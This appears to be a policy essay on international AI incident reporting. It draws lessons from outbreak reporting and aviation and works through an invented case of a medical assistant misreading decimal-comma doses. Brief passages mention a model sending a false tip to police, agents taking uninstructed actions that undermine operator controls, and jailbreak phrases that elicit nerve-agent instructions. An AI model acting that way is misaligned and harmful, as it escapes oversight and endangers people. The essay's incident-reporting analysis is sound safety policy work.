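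Poorer countries will therefore seldom be the first to learn of a failure inside a laboratory in California, but they may receive warnings about models built elsewhere or find failures in models already in use. Even when people in these countries run into such failures, their governments may not hear about them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that only 25 countries have reports or platforms for monitoring and evaluating AI governance.

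### A hypothetical report

In this invented example, a middle-income country's AI institute tests a medical assistant that a foreign company sells to hospitals around the world. The country's doctors write decimals with a comma, as is common in much of Europe and Latin America. In 2% of test questions, the assistant overlooks the comma and reads a dose of 0,5 milligrams as 5, a tenfold error. The institute reports the fault to the supplier and other governments, adding that it probably affects every country that uses decimal commas and that hospitals can avoid it if their software changes decimal commas to points before the assistant reads them.

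The supplier switches the assistant off in that country and keeps selling it elsewhere. Several governments also stop buying medical software from the country's own firms, some of which use the same model, but keep buying similar software from firms in richer countries. Suppose the country accounts for 3% of the assistant's use in places that write decimals with a comma.

| Who | What happens to them |
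|---|---|
| Patients in the reporting country | They avoid the dosing error, but their doctors lose a useful tool |
| Software firms in the reporting country | They lose foreign contracts |
| Patients in other countries with decimal commas | They still face 97% of the original danger |
| The supplier | It loses 3% of its sales in the affected countries |

The restrictions show that the supplier and the governments believed the institute about the error. But they ignored its assessment of how far the error extended and how to avoid it. Governments had responded to Omicron in a similar way, accepting South Africa's alarm while rejecting its scientists' advice about borders.

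The supplier has a better excuse than those governments did, at least on the first day, because switching the assistant off protects patients in the country that reported the fault, whereas a British flight ban did nothing to protect South Africans. But the supplier can test the same questions in Spanish or German within hours, and after that it can hardly claim not to know whether the fault exists elsewhere.

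### Protecting reports without excusing negligence

The meningitis evidence from Africa suggests that governments report more when reporting brings help. For AI, some authors already recommend making disclosure safer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggested protecting developers who take part in a reporting scheme from legal liability. GovAI recommends testing such "safe harbours" to encourage early and candid reports. The EU's Code of Practice includes a weaker protection, the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues note.

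How much protection a company needs depends, as it does for a government with an outbreak, on the chance q that someone exposes what it hides. Suppose a known failure costs the company F in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, plus an extra penalty H if the company hid it. A company that cares only about these costs reports if

F < q(F + H)

H has to be larger than F if q is 0.5, and more than nine times F if q is 0.1. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation would therefore do little to persuade a company that expects a $100 million lawsuit to report a problem. However, H also includes the trust a company loses when a cover-up comes out.

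A regulator could instead reduce what companies lose when they report a failure. With F and H both at 100 and q at 0.1, a company that hides a failure loses 20 on average, so a safe harbour would have to cancel more than 80% of F to make reporting the better choice. That would excuse a great deal of negligence. If independent testers raised q to 0.6, the company would lose 120 on average by hiding the failure and would report it even without a safe harbour. The AI institute in the hypothetical is one of those testers. The numbers are invented, but by this reasoning, protecting such institutes may be a better way to get companies to report than forgiving the companies.

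Victims have the strongest objection to a safe harbour. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff has to prove. If courts can't use the report, the family of a patient who received ten times the right dose may have no evidence. A fairer rule would protect the company's analysis of its mistakes but let courts see the underlying records. This would do little for victims unless developers had a duty to keep those records, and GovAI recommends specifying which data they must preserve.

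None of this would help the institute much, since it was not at fault. It needs a rule that a supplier may not cut off a customer or an outside tester for reporting a failure. Even then, the supplier in the hypothetical could say it had withdrawn the assistant for safety, and the institute would struggle to prove otherwise.

### No-blame reporting in aviation

Politicians and researchers often cite aviation as a model. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

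The best-known scheme is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, has the space agency NASA run it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA cannot, with some exceptions, use them to penalise the senders. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975 and say that some contained information about hazards that no other source had supplied.

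A private pilot describes one such report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction to stay out of a restricted area. The pilot thought he had permission to enter and briefly flew through a corner of it. No harm resulted, but other pilots could make the same mistake, and he would have had little reason to report it if he might lose his licence for doing so.

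This protection covers individuals who admit to mistakes, but airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator. The closest equivalent in AI would be an engineer who reports that her team skipped a safety test. A company that wants immunity for selling a dangerous product is asking for much more protection than the pilot received.

The scheme has also been hard to copy. American railways have a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. They also have almost no unions, and unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. AI harms occur in many industries, so no single group of professionals would see most of them.

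This weakens the case for relying on goodwill alone. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) argues for compulsory reporting modelled on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to present its evidence that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of any event that weakened that evidence. The agency could examine the model and order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

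Compulsory reporting depends heavily on definitions. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident.

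The two approaches can work together. A law can require companies to report serious failures, while staff report near misses confidentially to a separate body. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a similar mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for the United States. Ortega's regime would still do little for the country in the hypothetical, because a dosing error in foreign hospitals probably wouldn't threaten American national security.

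### Restrictions with reasons, an end date and outside review

Travel restrictions on Uganda continued after it had stopped its Ebola outbreak, partly because each government reviewed its own restrictions. Criticism of those restrictions suggests a rule for AI, although the critics did not discuss AI. Whoever restricts an AI product in only one country should publish the evidence, say whether products still on sale elsewhere have the same fault, and set a date for someone else to review the decision.

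In the hypothetical, the supplier would have to explain why the assistant was too dangerous for the reporting country's hospitals but safe enough for Germany's. It couldn't, so it would have to either withdraw the assistant in Germany too or restore it in the reporting country with the comma fix. Governments that had stopped buying the reporting country's software would have to show that it was worse than other products built on the same model.

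Restrictions on software can end more sensibly than travel bans. WHO has to wait 42 days to be reasonably sure that an Ebola outbreak is over, but a supplier can repeat the test that revealed a software fault. A government could therefore lift its restriction as soon as the product passes, and treat the end date only as a limit. It would need to vary the test questions, because a supplier could train the model to answer the original ones correctly without fixing the underlying problem.

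One objection is that a company, unlike a government that has accepted the International Health Regulations, has no general duty to keep serving a country. If leaving becomes difficult, some companies may never enter small markets. Governments also often ignore their duty to give reasons under Article 43 of the Regulations, so it is weak evidence that such duties work.

Contracts could help hospitals get information from suppliers. 林 (2026), in *AI事故誰通報？*, advises Taiwanese institutions to ask suppliers in writing which failures they must disclose and how quickly. Hospitals could also insist on notice and reasons before a supplier withdraws. One hospital in a small country has little bargaining power, so several countries might do better by buying or negotiating together. *Global Index on Responsible AI* recommends this kind of coordination among countries of the global South. The institute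 might also find an ally in a larger market affected by the same fault. European regulators, for example, would want to know about a dosing error that affected their own patients, and the supplier would find them harder to ignore.

### Judging the finding and the advice separately

The South African scientists' alarm about Omicron, their reports of milder illness and their advice on borders each deserved a separate judgement. Similarly, if someone finds that an AI model makes a certain error, that finding should be judged separately from their views on how serious the error is and what to do about it.

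The institute can support its finding with the exact questions, the assistant's answers, the date and the model version. Other laboratories can then repeat the test with far fewer resources than they would need to confirm an outbreak. If they don't find the error, that may not mean the finding was wrong. If the error occurs in 2% of questions, a test of 50 independent questions has a 36% chance of missing it (0.98⁵⁰). With 200 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. A supplier's report of finding nothing after 50 questions is therefore weak evidence that the error is absent. The supplier may also have corrected the model since the institute's test, so it should say which version it tested.

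The institute needs other evidence to assess the risk. It may know that nurses in local hospitals rarely check the assistant's doses, which outsiders would not know. The supplier may know how often doctors elsewhere ask such questions. Each could be right about its own part, and a government that hears both should ask what evidence each has.

Officials have to act before they can settle every part of a report. They may reasonably treat a possible tenfold overdose as urgent even if the institute has guessed badly about how common it is. Assessing each claim separately would still help them choose a proportionate response, such as a warning to check doses instead of a ban.

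Strategic false reports are a bigger problem in AI than in public health. A country that invents an outbreak mostly harms its own tourism and trade, but one that invents a failure in a foreign model may help a domestic competitor. A rival company could do the same through a friendly laboratory. This is a good reason to demand evidence that others can check, but not to trust institutes in poorer countries less, since a rich country with its own AI industry has at least as much to gain. Regulators could penalise deliberate fabrication, but penalising honest mistakes would lead institutes to report only when they were certain.

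Reports of harm are harder to verify than test results because nobody can rerun the events. Showing that the assistant contributed to a patient's death may also require records that only the hospital and the supplier have.

### Evidence, fixes and credit for finders

Indonesia supplied virus samples and then struggled to obtain the vaccines, and Liberian officials did not hear about research on Liberians' own blood. An AI institute could end up in a similar position if it gives a model's supplier a set of questions that the model reliably gets wrong. The questions help the supplier improve its product, but the institute has no guarantee that it will learn what caused the error or get credit for finding it.

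Again by inference from the health cases, a fair exchange would require the supplier to tell the institute how often the error had occurred in the institute's country, provide the correction there as early as anywhere else, and name the institute when publishing the finding. Patients elsewhere would benefit too, because an institute that gets something back is more likely to report the next failure.

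Affected outsiders currently can't count on even a prompt warning. Anthropic noticed its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police could at least complain to a company in their own country. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such episodes, though governments are demanding change.

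Suppliers can fairly object that their records contain patients' data and trade secrets, but the institute mostly needs counts of errors in its own country, which reveal little of either. If it needs more detail, an intermediary could examine the records. The Future Society recommends trusted bodies like those in cybersecurity, which collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and pass on anonymised lessons. To avoid reproducing the problem, such a body would need members from outside the richest countries.

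Some disclosures would help attackers. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, which people need to hear about to learn from them, and security weaknesses, which are more dangerous to share. Telling every hospital about the comma error gives an attacker very little. If the institute instead found a phrase that made a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the supplier should keep the phrase secret until it has distributed the correction. Other governments could still know that a serious weakness existed and when to expect a fix.

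A company might use this argument to keep an embarrassing failure secret indefinitely, so someone other than the company should set the deadline. A deadline has less effect for models that people download and run themselves. The institute can inspect such a model without the developer's permission, but the developer can't make every user install a correction. Publishing the phrase could put people at risk for years, so the institute may be able to safely issue only a general warning.

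### Who decides what counts as harm

Two editions of the Global Health Security Index did not cover whether health facilities had electricity, and definitions of AI harm may have similar gaps. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds can miss gradual harms and harms that fall mainly on marginalised groups.

Even a damage threshold that seems neutral can favour richer countries. One of the criteria for a catastrophe in California's law is more than $1 billion in property damage. Damage of $600 million would not meet it, even in a country with a $20 billion economy, where it would equal 3% of annual output.

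American guidance from October 2026 has a different gap. Hoefer summarizes its definition of a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, but the hypothetical dosing error would not, because the assistant answered the question a doctor asked. A definition based on developers' fear of losing control can therefore exclude the failure that matters most to a hospital, though other reporting rules might still cover it.

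Governments and companies are now discussing common definitions, so countries that want to influence those definitions have to take part early. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for shared incident grades and fast notification, but did not say who should receive the reports. 林 reports that OpenAI wants the United States to lead work on technical standards and named institutes in ten other countries, including Kenya and India, as possible partners. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot so that countries and companies could learn from each other's incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that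 the pilot would be voluntary, cover near misses and begin with shared incident categories, but has no timetable.

The Future Society recommends that governments help shape these categories to fit their own priorities instead of inheriting them. General commitments to fairness are a weak substitute for doing so. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) reports that the health regulations have included equity and solidarity as principles of interpretation since their 2024 amendments. Governments still imposed blanket restrictions during the Ebola epidemic of 2026.

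The main danger in letting each country add to the list of reportable harms is that some governments will include criticism of themselves. Wei and Heim note that China already requires companies to report "illegal content" produced with generative AI. If an international system accepted every national definition, it could become a tool for censorship, and companies would have to sort through hundreds of incompatible rules.

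A short common list of reportable incidents could reduce both problems. It would cover deaths, serious injuries, major disruption and loss of control, and countries could propose additions backed by evidence of harm to people. The country in the hypothetical might ask that repeated dosing errors count even before a patient dies. Countries that write decimals with a point would lose little by agreeing, and their hospitals would hear about the next dosing error sooner.
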